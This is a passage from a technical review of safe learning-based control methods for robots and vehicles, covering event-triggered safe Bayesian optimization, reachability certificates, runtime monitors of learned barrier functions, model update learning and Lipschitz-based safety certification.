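*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) adds a check for surprises to SafeOpt. SafeOpt assumes that the function it explores never changes, so once it certifies a setting as safe, the setting stays certified. But a drone can wear or be given a new task, and settings that used to be safe may then cause a crash. The paper's algorithm, ETSO, tunes four settings of the position controller on a small quadrotor and scores each flight by how closely the drone passed a series of waypoints.

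After each flight, ETSO compares the score J with the GP's prediction μ for the settings θ that it used. It starts again from a backup controller if

|J − μ(θ)| > √ρ·σ(θ) + w,

where ρ grows slowly with the number of flights since the last reset and w allows for noise. If the function is a random draw from the GP and hasn't changed, the difference stays within this limit in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and a common choice for the growth of ρ, the limit in round 10 is about four standard deviations of the prediction plus four of the noise. Such a wide limit can miss dangerous changes, so Holzapfel and colleagues multiply the first term by ¾ and the second by ¼. They thereby give up the proven limit on false alarms. But a false alarm only sends the drone back to its backup controller.

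The backup controller uses the manufacturer's default settings, so unlike Fisac and colleagues' safe controller, it doesn't come from the model in doubt. After a reset, ETSO discards the old data except for the reading that caused the alarm, flies with the backup controller and explores again from there. It also recalculates the safety threshold from the backup controller's latest score, so the threshold drops if the change has made the backup fly worse.

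Their safety proof needs two assumptions beyond SafeOpt's. The first is that the backup controller is safe after every possible change. The second is that ETSO detects every change that matters, and that the settings in use when the change happens don't cause a crash. The drone has to survive the flight that reveals the change because ETSO checks the score only after a flight, whereas Fisac and colleagues' check can act during the flight.

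To imitate a change in the drone, Holzapfel and colleagues weakened the controller that keeps it level. They compared ETSO with two versions of SafeOpt, one that stops exploring after a fixed number of flights and one that never stops.

| Test | Crashes with ETSO | Crashes with SafeOpt, exploration stopped | Crashes with SafeOpt, exploration continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, leveling gains cut to 65% | 0 of 50 runs | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
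| Real drone, leveling gains cut to 40% | 0 of 10 runs | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The simulation shows how dangerous it is to continue exploring with an outdated safe set, but not that the trigger is better than simply stopping, since the version that stopped never crashed either. On the real drone, even settings that SafeOpt had already chosen became unsafe in some runs. But ETSO had only ten runs, and if its true crash rate were 20%, it would still have about an 11% chance of finishing all ten without a crash. In one of those runs, the trigger never fired.

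The tests also introduced each change after ETSO had finished exploring, when the trigger is most sensitive because ETSO repeats settings whose score it can predict well. During exploration, ETSO deliberately picks uncertain settings, where σ(θ) is large, which raises the limit. A change during this stage would be harder to detect.

### Recomputing the certificate faster

Fisac and colleagues needed λ partly because certificates took so long to compute. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) has since presented a solver that computes them much faster for small problems. On a single workstation graphics card, it computes the unsafe states of a standard three-variable pursuit problem 112 times per second, and those of a four-variable one 61 times per second. On a small computer of the kind robots carry, it solved the three-variable problem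 66 times per second, using a coarser grid.

Problems with more variables are still slow to solve. The four-variable problem used 31 grid points per variable and took 16 milliseconds. Six variables at the same resolution would need 961 times as many cells, which would take about 15 seconds if the time grew only in proportion. A fast solver also doesn't check whether the disturbance lies within the interval it is given. If it doesn't, the drone's safety certificate is wrong, even if it is recomputed 100 times per second. The program also has to refit the GP, which was too slow for Fisac and colleagues to do after every reading.

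Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, avoid the large grid by describing the reachable states with zonotopes, simple symmetric shapes that a computer can add and transform with little computation. They flew a small quadrotor through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air reflected from the walls disturbed it more and more. A regression model uses the recent past to predict the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance over the next few steps, and the safety calculation allows for three standard deviations either side of the mean. The learner's action passes if the drone can't hit an obstacle and can still get back to its current state.

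With these updated limits, the learner had more freedom than under a fixed worst-case assumption. But the method assumes that the near future will follow the patterns in recent data. The team notes that it doesn't cover events like a person suddenly pushing the drone in flight.

Another option is to prepare one certificate for many conditions in advance. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) trains a certificate that takes road friction, the shape of the road's boundaries and disturbance strength as inputs. A full-scale vehicle that used it near its handling limit stayed within the boundaries in every session, on tracks not used in training. The certificate covers a change from dry to wet roads if the system receives the new friction value. If that value is too high, the certificate is too permissive, just as an ordinary one would be.

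### Checks on learned certificates

Robots that steer by camera have far too many variables for V to be computed on a grid, so researchers often train a neural network to approximate it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the errors of such a network to set the threshold at which a learned safe policy takes over. At each step, the method compares the safety value that the network predicted for an action with the value it calculates from the next observation. It subtracts a margin from later predictions, and the margin grows when the network's predictions have been too high and shrinks when they haven't. The safe policy takes over if the reduced prediction is too low.

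The method guarantees that, in the long run, the share of steps on which the network's predictions are too optimistic by more than the margin approaches a limit that the user chooses, which was 20% in the main driving test. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee, and they don't certify the safe policy that takes over. The method also needs errors to learn from, so it can't guarantee that the first one will be harmless.

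In a harder simulated driving task, the car took 140 unsafe steps per 1,000 with a fixed threshold and 36 with the 20% limit, and it reached about as many goals with either. A step counted as unsafe if the learned network gave the state a low value, so the experiment shows that the car avoided states the network rated as dangerous, not necessarily that it avoided collisions.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test a certificate without relying on a model of the dynamics. Their barrier function B must never be negative, must be at least 1 at every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from a starting state x₀ is at most B(x₀). Engineers can ensure the first two conditions when they construct B, but the third depends on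 the real dynamics.

The test works like a series of bets that B will rise. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + b·(change in B), where b is the size of the bet. If the certificate is valid, these bets can't make money on average, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A stake of 20 is therefore grounds for an alarm, however long the test has been running. λ, by contrast, is a meaningful probability only if the GP's assumptions are right.

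How early the alarm comes depends on the bets. The simplest choice, b = 1/B, makes the stake equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.05, the stake reaches 20 only when B reaches 1, and by then the robot may already be in an unsafe state. Cao and colleagues adapt the bets to recent changes and stop betting while B is falling. If B first drops to 0.01 and then climbs, betting on the whole climb and nothing else would raise the alarm at B = 0.2.

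In a trial with a learned robot policy, the alarm triggered a preset intervention and reduced the number of unsafe runs, adding 0.43 milliseconds per step. The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, with no matching limit on missed ones. A robot can move towards danger without triggering an alarm if its path is still statistically consistent with the certificate.

Engineers can also use similar tests to choose how cautious a certificate should be. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) measures how far the observed safety value falls below the model's prediction at each step, and uses these shortfalls as evidence for selecting a safety margin. The method starts with a conservative margin that must already cover the model's error, so engineers need a valid bound on that error before the first reading.

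## Ruling out candidate models by safe experiments

A runtime check can show that a model is wrong, but the learner then needs another model to continue with. Justified speculative control has no other model, so it lets the learner take any action until a transition fits the old one again. In Fulton and Platzer's next method, model update learning (*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*), the learner starts with several verified models, takes only actions that are safe under all of them, and deletes each model that an observation contradicts. The remaining models are the uncertainty set, which is finite, so it is easy to see which experiments can shrink it.

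### The algorithm

Each model on the list has the same parts as the single model in justified speculative control: differential equations, a control program with a computer-checked safety proof, a controller monitor and a model monitor. In each control cycle, the learner takes three steps:

1. It deletes every model whose model monitor rejects the last transition.
2. It finds the actions that pass the controller monitors of all the remaining models.
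3. It picks one of these actions with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, carries it out and records the result.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and the learner has two candidate models of its brakes. In one, the brakes deliver their full force and slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. In the other, they deliver half that force. The stopping distance is 33 metres under the first model and 67 metres under the second, so the learner has to start braking 67 metres from the obstacle while both models remain possible. But if it first tries the brakes for one second on an empty stretch of road, the speed falls by either 6 or 3 metres per second, which rules out one of the models. If the speed falls by 6, the learner can brake at 33 metres from then on, so falsifying the half-force model enlarges the certified safe set.

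The models come from what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates. An update changes a model's equations and adjusts the control program and the proof to match, so that the new model is verified too. One update adds a disturbance to the equations and widens the controller's margins to allow for it. Another turns a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and makes the controller keep clear of the whole circle. A third derives linear equations from records of earlier runs and produces a controller and a proof to go with them. Engineers usually apply the updates at design time, because recomputing the proofs takes too long during operation.

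A longer list of candidate models covers more possibilities but leaves fewer safe actions. If a robot doesn't know whether an obstacle will stay still, move in a straight line or weave from side to side, it has to avoid every place the obstacle could reach under any of the three models. Some combinations of models leave no safe action. Suppose a car must brake under one model because the vehicle ahead is about to stop, but must not brake under another because the truck behind can't slow down in time. The method assumes that at least one action is always safe under every remaining model.

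### The safety theorem

Fulton and Platzer prove by induction that the system never enters an unsafe state if an accurate model of the environment is on the initial list. At the start, the system is safe and the accurate model is on the list. If both are true at some step, the next action has to pass the accurate model's controller monitor, among others. That model's proof then covers the action, and the environment behaves as the model predicts, so the next state is safe. The observed transition also fits the accurate model, so the learner keeps it on the list, and both conditions are true at the next step.

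This argument doesn't depend on the other models. They can only remove actions from the learner's options, so even a model that is far too permissive does no harm as long as the accurate one is also on the list.

The claim that the learner never deletes the accurate model holds only if the monitor raises no false alarms. In justified speculative control, a false alarm lifts the restrictions temporarily, but here it would permanently delete the accurate model, and the safety theorem would no longer apply.

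Measurement errors can do the same. If the car's speedometer can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres per second, the measured drop in speed can be off by 1, and a monitor that requires an exact match would soon delete every model. A monitor with an allowance of 1 can still tell full brakes from half brakes, since the measured drop is between 5 and 7 with full brakes and between 2 and 4 with half brakes. But it may fail to tell full brakes from brakes at 90%, because the predicted drops differ by only 0.6. Four seconds of braking would separate these two models, with predicted drops of 24 and 21.6, but a monitor that checks each second separately never compares those totals.

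### Choosing experiments that separate the models

The basic algorithm deletes a model only when the results of its ordinary actions happen to contradict that model. An active version looks for distinguishing actions, whose results remove a wrong model from the list. To find them, it compares the next states that the models predict for each permitted action and looks for differences. A parameter called the elimination rate sets how often it runs such an experiment instead of pursuing its reward.

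Fulton and Platzer prove that the list eventually shrinks to the accurate model alone, with probability 1, under a demanding condition. In every state, each wrong model must have an action that is safe under all the models and that distinguishes it from the accurate one. If there are k wrong models and each step removes at least one with probability e, the probability that any are left after n steps is at most

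Σ C(n, j)·eʲ·(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j steps out of n. With four wrong models and e = 0.2, this limit is 41% after 20 steps and 0.6% after 50.

The condition is so strong that even the two brake models fail it when the car is parked, since both predict that the car will stay where it is. This failure is harmless because the car can drive off and then brake. In other cases, the learner can never reach a state where the models' predictions differ.

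Suppose a car is approaching a marker at the top of a slope that runs down to a river. In one model the road beyond the marker is dry, and in the other it is icy. The models are identical up to the marker. The slope accelerates the car by about 1 metre per second squared, and brakes on ice can slow it by only 0.5, so under the icy model a car that passes the marker ends up in the river, however slowly it was going. A learner that must stay safe under both models can therefore never drive past the marker. Everything it observes before the marker fits both models, so it can never rule either out. The car is safe whichever model is true, but if the road is dry, the learner never finds out.

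The experiment becomes possible if the road is level and clear for 50 metres beyond the marker. At 5 metres per second, the car would need 25 metres to stop on ice, so creeping past the marker is safe under both models. If the car then brakes for a second, it stops on a dry road but is still moving at 4.5 metres per second on an icy one. The theorem doesn't cover this case either, because 100 metres before the marker no single action separates the models. The active algorithm considers only the next action, so it won't drive to the marker to run the test. It will get there only in pursuit of its reward or by chance.

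### An experiment that spoils a better one

Looking only one step ahead can also waste an opportunity. Fulton and Platzer give a counterexample in a footnote, with one quantity, x, that must never be negative. At time zero the learner can set x to 0 or 1. After that, x changes at a rate F, and the three models are F = 0, F = 5 and F = x. Both settings are safe under all three models because x never falls in any of them.

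| Model | x after one second, from x = 0 | x after one second, from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| F = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F = 5 | 5 | 6 |
| F = x | 0 | 2.72 |

Suppose the truth is F = 0. If the learner sets x to 1, it eliminates both wrong models. If it sets x to 0, it eliminates F = 5 but not F = x, because F = x and F = 0 both leave x at zero. Both choices count as active experiments, since each eliminates at least one model. But the clock never returns to zero, so a learner that chose 0 can't set x to 1 later and can never eliminate F = x. Choosing 0 does no harm here because all three models permit the same actions, but it would matter a great deal if the remaining wrong model kept the learner away from the only useful part of its environment.

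A learner that planned its experiments as a sequence would choose 1. Computer scientists study such planning using multiple-environment Markov decision processes, in which an agent knows the states and actions but not which of several transition functions applies. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) gives an example with three environments and three final guesses, where each guess leads to the target in only one environment. To be certain of reaching the target, the agent must first visit states where it can learn which environment it is in. The paper's algorithm looks for a policy that reaches the target with probability 1 in every environment, so it has to plan those visits from the start.

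This field also defines what an observation can rule out. In *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025), the agent's knowledge after a series of transitions is the set of environments in which all those transitions are possible. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that when there are only two environments, a single transition that exists in just one of them identifies the environment, and a good strategy should then switch at once to the best policy for it. Model update learning deletes models by the same logic.

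That logic doesn't use probabilities. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) distinguishes revealing actions, which can produce a transition that is impossible in one of the environments, from actions whose outcomes differ only in probability between environments. Suppose a valve sticks in 1% of operations under one model and in 10% under another. A hundred operations without sticking are almost 14,000 times as likely under the first model, but they are possible under both, so a monitor that checks only what is possible would keep both models. A statistical rule could discard the second model, but it would have some chance of discarding a true one.

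Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), an overview of their work on software-controlled machines, defend the stricter approach on safety grounds. A disturbance with a probability of 5% can still occur during a long drive, so they see no argument that ignoring it is safe. The drawback is that the learner may have to restrict its actions indefinitely to suit an extremely unlikely model.

### The cruise-control experiment

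Fulton and Platzer tested model update learning on a simulated car that follows another car. An unknown factor p multiplied the command for relative acceleration, and p changed at random between episodes but stayed fixed within each one. Two of their updates added p to the equations and produced verified controllers for its possible values. The learner identified the right value while driving.

Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps each, model update learning broke no safety constraint and had 204 fewer crashes than justified speculative control. It also earned a substantially higher total reward, so the learner didn't avoid crashes merely by staying far behind.

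The comparison favoured model update learning because its designers knew that the error would be a constant factor, whereas justified speculative control had a single model with no such factor. The 204 crashes therefore measure the value of having the right kind of alternative among the candidate models. The experiment also came close to meeting the condition of the convergence theorem, because any acceleration or braking gives different results for different values of p. In the example of the road to the river, no permitted action distinguishes the candidates in this way.

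The tests produced no violations, as the safety theorem predicts when the accurate model is on the list. Fulton and Platzer designed the tests to meet that condition, so they don't show what happens when the accurate model is missing from the list. The result does support their implementation, which used simplified simulations and monitors they had translated into Python by hand.

In another test, a car had to cross an intersection with another car and then avoid a pedestrian who might step into a crosswalk. The learner had to restore the full list of models between tasks, because a model that is false at the intersection may be true at the crosswalk. Restoring the list also protects against changes in the environment if the engineers know when those changes occur. But if a car deletes the icy-road model on a dry road and the road then freezes halfway through a task, the car no longer has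 the model it needs.

### When the true model is not on the list

Suppose the engineers list two models, one with brakes at full force and one with brakes at half force, but the real brakes deliver 80% of full force. In the first second of braking, the speed falls by 4.8 metres per second instead of the predicted 6 or 3, so the learner deletes both models early and without any damage. If the measurements are exact and the monitors raise no false alarms, the empty list proves that the true model was never on it.

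The published algorithm handles an empty list badly. It allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model, and when no models remain, every action meets that condition. The learner then loses all its restrictions, much as a shield does in Alshiekh and colleagues' paradise state. The pseudocode doesn't check for an empty list, although one line would be enough. In their overview, Fulton and Platzer suggest that when no models remain, the system could use models without a safety proof, but only as a last resort.

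The half-brakes model was also useful, even though it was false, because a car that brakes early enough for half brakes will certainly stop with brakes at 80%. A learner that deletes the model loses that guarantee along with the wrong prediction. Engineers can avoid this by using a single model in which the brakes deliver anything between 50% and 100%. The test would not rule out that model, and the car would stay safe, but the learner would keep braking at 67 metres however good the brakes were.

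Feng and colleagues think finite lists cannot express many kinds of uncertainty. Their method uses adjustable bounds on unknown parameters, so the learner could find that the brakes deliver 80% even if 80% was not on a list. But the method doesn't guarantee that a useful observation will arrive, or by when. The bounds also depend on an assumed formula, so an error of a different form can still lie outside them. Fulton and Platzer similarly relax their own assumption, requiring only that some sequence of model updates leads from a listed model to the accurate one. The engineers must then foresee the type of error, but not its exact form.

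A wrong model can also stay on the list because no safe action exposes it. Suppose the road beyond the marker is dry but a bridge there has collapsed. Both the dry and the icy model are wrong, and no observation before the marker will contradict either. The icy model happens to keep the car away from the bridge, but only because it predicts ice. If the engineers had listed only the dry model, the same observations would have supported it until the car drove past the marker, since even years of correct predictions before the marker are not evidence about the bridge.

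In other cases the violation comes first, and deleting a false model can cause it. Suppose the brakes deliver their full force when cool but only 60% when hot. The list again contains the full-brakes and half-brakes models. A few early tests with cool brakes eliminate the half-brakes model, and the learner starts to brake 33 metres from the obstacle. When it does so after a long descent, the hot brakes need 56 metres to stop the car, so it hits the obstacle at almost 13 metres per second. The monitor rejects the last remaining model after the first second of braking, emptying the list, but by then the car is 15 metres from the obstacle and still travelling at 16 metres per second.

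If the half-brakes model had still been on the list, the learner would have braked at 67 metres and stopped with 11 metres to spare. The early tests had correctly shown that the brakes weren't at half force. But braking early enough for half-force brakes also protected against a fault that nobody had listed, and the learner lost that protection when it deleted the model. Correctly deleting a model can therefore make the system less safe, unless the true model is on the list, in which case deletion can only remove unnecessary restrictions.

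Safe actions alone cannot show whether a list of candidate models contains the true one or has errors that no safe action can reveal. Engineers can check beforehand which pairs of listed models no jointly safe action can distinguish. Any evidence for choosing between the models in those pairs has to come from outside safe operation. The check doesn't help with models that nobody thought to list.

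### A hypothesis set that collapses onto its boundary

Experiments can rule out every model in a list, but they may only shrink a continuous range of parameters, so misspecification has to be detected another way. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a sign of misspecification in where the range shrinks to. The robot has a model of how it moves, but it has to learn from a person's corrections which movements that person considers safe. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it plans a short way ahead, takes the first action and then plans again.

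The robot counts a planned path ξ as safe if

φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0.

The engineers choose the features φ, which are measurable properties of the path, and the robot learns the weights θ. It starts with a box that contains all the candidate weights. When the robot gets too close to danger, the person pushes it or presses a key, and the robot uses only the direction of this correction.

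A robot can infer two things from each correction. Its current plan was probably still safe by the person's standards, because people usually correct a robot before an accident. The direction of the push also shows how the plan should change to improve the combination of safety and progress on the task. Each inference rules out all the weight vectors on one side of a plane, and the robot's next estimate is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region. With this choice, each correction removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, where r is the number of weights.

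This limits how many corrections the robot can need. In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, the initial box had an area of 64. Any weights within 0.02 of the true ones were acceptable, and these form a disc with an area of about 0.00126. Each correction at least halves the remaining area, so 16 corrections would leave less than 0.001. That is too small to contain the disc, which correct cuts can never remove, so the robot must find acceptable weights within 16 corrections. (Xie and colleagues calculate 17.28, apparently because they left π out of the disc's area.) In 50 runs, the robot needed 11.8 corrections on average.

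Xie and colleagues prove that if all the acceptable weights lie outside the box, the remaining region shrinks to zero volume on the boundary of the box. Each cut keeps everything on one side of a plane, including the acceptable weights outside the box. If a point well inside the box also survived every cut, the whole region between that point and the acceptable weights would survive too. Part of that region lies inside the box and has positive volume, which contradicts the volume shrinking to zero. The algorithm therefore checks whether its final estimate is within a small distance of the boundary, and if so reports that the hypothesis set is probably wrong.

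They tested this on the pendulum with a box that allowed weights only up to 0.8, although one of the true weights was 1. The estimates moved steadily towards the boundary, and the algorithm stopped after the seventh correction.

The signal is reliable if some choice of weights outside the box would explain the person's corrections, if the corrections are right on average, and if enough of them arrive. The first condition allows the engineers to be wrong about the size of the weights but not about the features. If no combination of the features can represent the person's idea of safety, the corrections may contradict one another, but the region still never becomes empty, because every cut passes through its centre and leaves part of it. The region can therefore shrink to a point in the middle of the box, where the boundary test finds nothing wrong. The shrinking isn't evidence of success,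 since it happens at the guaranteed rate whether or not the corrections make sense.

Human mistakes have a similar effect. One wrong correction can remove the true weights from a box that originally contained them. The region may then shrink to a point in the interior, where the boundary test would miss the error, or to a point on the boundary, where the test would wrongly indicate that the box had excluded the true weights. The test can also raise a false alarm if the true weights are inside the box but very close to its edge. In a study with 15 participants, the robots learned successfully in 89.3% of trials in each of two simulated games and in 84% of trials with a real arm that poured water. Xie and colleagues attribute most of the failures to wrong corrections.

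The last condition depends on where the robot goes. In one of the games, a drone had to fly through a gate to targets that were all higher than the gate. It was always climbing as it approached, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge. The learned boundary matched the top edge well but was unrelated to the bottom edge. The algorithm stops when the user is satisfied, before it reaches the boundary test, and participants were satisfied with the drone's flights. Xie and colleagues expect the same drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate.

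## Safety rules that do not rest on the learned model

In SafeOpt, the Gaussian process (GP) is used both to choose the next experiment and to determine which settings are safe, so a wrong kernel or norm bound can wreck the machine as well as waste experiments. Two methods keep the GP's errors from undermining the safety guarantee. LoSBO certifies settings as safe without the GP. Online conformal calibration still uses the GP to certify settings, but widens its confidence band when too many experiments turn out to be unsafe.

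### Certificates from a slope limit and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues developed LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. The engineers supply a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a reading y at a setting x, LoSBO certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the settings and h is the safety threshold. Earlier certificates remain in force. SafeOpt's rule has the same form, but it starts from the lower end of the GP's interval instead of y − E.

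The reading y at x is off by at most E, so the true value there is at least y − E. The function falls by at most L per unit of distance, so its value at x′ is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′), which is at least h. The seed is safe, and every later experiment uses a setting certified this way, so no experiment breaks the constraint. If L and E are valid, safety is certain, whereas SafeOpt's theorem leaves a probability δ of failure even when all its conditions hold.

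LoSBO's safety proof doesn't use the GP. The algorithm uses the GP only to find potential expanders and maximizers inside the certified safe set and to choose the most uncertain of them. The factor β is therefore an ordinary tuning parameter, so engineers can change it during a run, and they can refit the kernel at any time.

Suppose a function starts at 1 and falls steadily by 1.75 per unit, so it crosses the safety threshold of 0 at about x = 0.57. The engineers set L = 2 and E = 0.1, both valid bounds, and measure a value of 1 at x = 0. LoSBO then certifies settings up to x = 0.45. Now suppose the GP is badly wrong and puts the function's value at x = 0.4 between 0.8 and 1, when the true value is 0.3. SafeOpt's rule would use the lower bound of 0.8 and certify everything up to x = 0.8, where the true value is −0.4. Under LoSBO, the learner measures at x = 0.4, reads 0.3 and extends the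 certified set only to x = 0.5.

The reading of 0.3 also shows that the GP's band was wrong, since the true value can't be above 0.4. That reading came from a setting that was safe whatever the GP predicted. Engineers can therefore test a GP inside the certified set, discard it if it fails, and try another, and the only risk comes from L and E. A GP that passes such tests may still be wrong outside the set, but under LoSBO such an error wastes experiments without making them less safe.

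### What LoSBO gains and loses

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO on the same 100 functions as SafeOpt, 10,000 times each. LoSBO never broke the constraint, and its final performance, 90.90%, was higher than that of any version of SafeOpt. Only 0.018% of its runs failed to start exploring, compared with almost a third for SafeOpt with the correct norm. LoSBO used β = 2, which is too small for a valid band on these functions, but the narrow band affected only the choice of experiments.

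The share of failed starts was low partly because the team drew each seed from an interval around the function's maximum where every value was at least E above the threshold. They also gave LoSBO the same valid L as SafeOpt. In further tests, they gave the GP a length scale that was four times too long or five times too short, or the wrong type of kernel. LoSBO's proof covers all these cases. The tests show how well LoSBO tolerates a bad GP, but none used a false L or a false E, so they don't show how it behaves when its own assumptions fail.

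LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding the best reachable setting. The proof relies on the GP's band to determine the certified set, because the band narrows as readings accumulate. LoSBO certifies from single readings and can't average them. Suppose the measurement error is at most 0.1, the engineers cautiously set E = 0.2, and the function is 0.08 above the threshold all around the seed. The highest possible reading is 0.18 above the threshold, so y − E is always below the threshold and the certified set never grows. SafeOpt with a valid band could average many readings, establish that the value is at least 0.06 above the threshold, and expand the certified set.

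A poor GP can also limit LoSBO's exploration. If the upper end of the GP's band is too low, no setting looks like a potential expander, and the learner stops trying to enlarge the set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, although they saw none in their experiments. They recommend adjusting β if exploration is poor, which is safe with LoSBO.

The simple form of the certificates also makes it possible to search without a grid. SafeOpt and LoSBO search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. But each reading in LoSBO certifies a ball around its setting, with radius (y − E − h)/L. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball directly, and Fiedler and colleagues ran it on a test function with ten parameters.

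### Testing the two limits

The safety of the whole procedure now depends on L and E. Any two readings, y₁ at x₁ and y₂ at x₂, provide a test of them. The true values differ by at most L·d(x₁, x₂), and each reading can be off by at most E, so if both limits are valid,

|y₁ − y₂| ≤ L·d(x₁, x₂) + 2E.

A larger difference refutes the pair of limits. Checking every pair of readings is enough to find any contradiction in the data, because if all pairs pass, at least one function with constant L lies within E of every reading. Milanese and Novara require such a function to exist for assumptions to be consistent with the data.

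Suppose L = 2 and E = 0.1, and the learner reads 1.0 at x = 0.2 and 0.5 at x = 0.3. The readings may differ by at most 2 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, but they differ by 0.5, so at least one limit is too small. The data don't show which, since raising either L to 3 or E to 0.15 would remove the contradiction. Repeated readings at one setting can test E alone, because the distance is then zero and L drops out. If two of these readings differ by more than 0.2, E is too small. This test carries no risk if the setting is known to be safe.

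In this example, the contradiction appears while the function is still well above the threshold, but at the edge of the certified set it may appear too late. With L = 2, E = 0.1 and a reading of 1 at x = 0, the edge is at x = 0.45. A reading there contradicts the limits only if it is below 1 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.1. If the error really is at most 0.1, the true value is then below 0, so the experiment has already broken the constraint.

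A larger noise allowance can reveal a wrong assumption before anything unsafe happens. Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the known noise limit for a different reason, which is that noise can make a safe setting look unsafe and an operator might respond with an emergency stop. With the doubled allowance, every newly certified setting has a true value at least one noise limit above the threshold, so its readings never fall below the threshold as long as the assumptions hold. A reading below the threshold therefore shows that the assumptions are wrong. On the dial, a noise limit of 0.1 and E = 0.2 move the edge to 0.4, where the true value should be at least 0.1. If it is really 0.05 and the noise is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, a quarter of the readings there are negative and expose the error while the setting is still safe.

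LoSBO's published pseudocode doesn't include the pair test, although the test needs no new measurements. Passing the test can't confirm that the limits are correct, because a steep drop may lie between two measured settings, and the largest measurement error may not have occurred yet.

*Data-driven system analysis of nonlinear systems using polynomial approximation* (2021) draws the same conclusion about limits on a function's higher derivatives, but offers a weaker check that uses additional data to bound the risk that an unseen sample falls outside the predicted range. In safe exploration, this check has the same gap as the coverage checks on Lyapunov methods, because the additional data also come only from inside the certified set.

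Estimating L from exploration data would require experiments that are already safe, so Fiedler and colleagues recommend using physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave the judgement to engineers in each case. They prefer L to the RKHS norm because engineers can interpret a slope and relate it to what they know about a machine. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* keeps the norm, but replaces the engineers' guess with a deliberate overestimate computed from data.

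### Several constraints and a real car

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extends LoSBO to several constraints, since a car can fail in more than one way. Each constraint has its own Lipschitz constant and noise limit. The method certifies a setting only if every constraint is sure to hold there, although the evidence for different constraints may come from different readings. The safety proof is the one for LoSBO, applied to each constraint in turn.

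The team used the method to tune the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra on a closed test track, where it drove at about 55 kilometres per hour on the straights. One constraint required the car to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. The other limited the car's rate of turning to 0.2 radians per second while it corrected for a sudden 1-metre sideways shift, which the software simulated on each lap. This second constraint was meant to catch controllers that track bends closely but oscillate on the straight.

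The car didn't stop between laps, so the algorithm had to choose the next settings before the results of the current lap arrived. Menn and colleagues added an invented data point to the GP, equal to its own prediction for the current settings, to keep the algorithm from choosing nearly the same settings again. In SafeOpt this point could also have affected the certified set, but in their method only real measurements produce certificates.

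In the first experiment, the team tuned one parameter over 15 laps and improved the controller's score by 70%. In the second, they tuned all three parameters over 13 laps and improved the score by about 28% from that experiment's starting point. Neither experiment broke a constraint.

These results show that the limits on L needn't be so strict that exploration becomes useless, but they are weaker evidence that the limits were valid. Menn and colleagues chose the limits using expert knowledge and simulations. They scaled each parameter to run from 0 to 1 and set L = 4 for the path constraint in the first experiment, which means that changing the parameter across its whole range can change the car's largest deviation by at most 4 metres. If the car strays 1 metre on one lap and the noise limit is 0.1 metres, the certificate reaches (2 − 1 − 0.1)/4, or 22.5% of the range, to either side. For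 the turning constraint, they used L = 3 in simulation and 1.5 on the car, which doubles the reach of each certificate. In simulation, an extension of SafeOpt to several constraints had no violations either, so a clean record doesn't show that the Lipschitz rule kept the car safe.

The experiments also showed how a noise limit can fail. Faults in the communication protocol sent some false measurements to the optimizer, and the team recovered the correct values from the logs only afterwards. They take the good outcome as a sign that the method is robust to such errors, but the proof does not cover them. If a false reading is too high by more than E, the optimizer can certify unsafe settings. Engineers who derive E from a sensor's accuracy may overlook errors in transmitting its signal.

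Refitting the GP's kernel during tuning made the simulation results more variable, and it worsened performance when the algorithm waited for each lap's result. But it couldn't affect safety, whereas Menn and colleagues cite earlier work in which refitting the kernel in SafeOpt led to violations.

### Widening the band after violations

Some applications have no usable limit on the slope but can tolerate occasional failures. Zhang, Park and Simeone developed the SAFE-BOCP algorithm for these applications in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023). It uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of prediction intervals according to how often earlier ones failed. Huriot and colleagues used the same idea to adjust the safety margin for their learned driving filter.

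SAFE-BOCP certifies a setting if the lower end of the GP's band is above the threshold, and it always keeps the seed in the certified set. The engineers choose the number of experiments, T, and the largest share of them that may be unsafe, α. The algorithm keeps a running score D. After each experiment it computes

D ← D + η(e − a),

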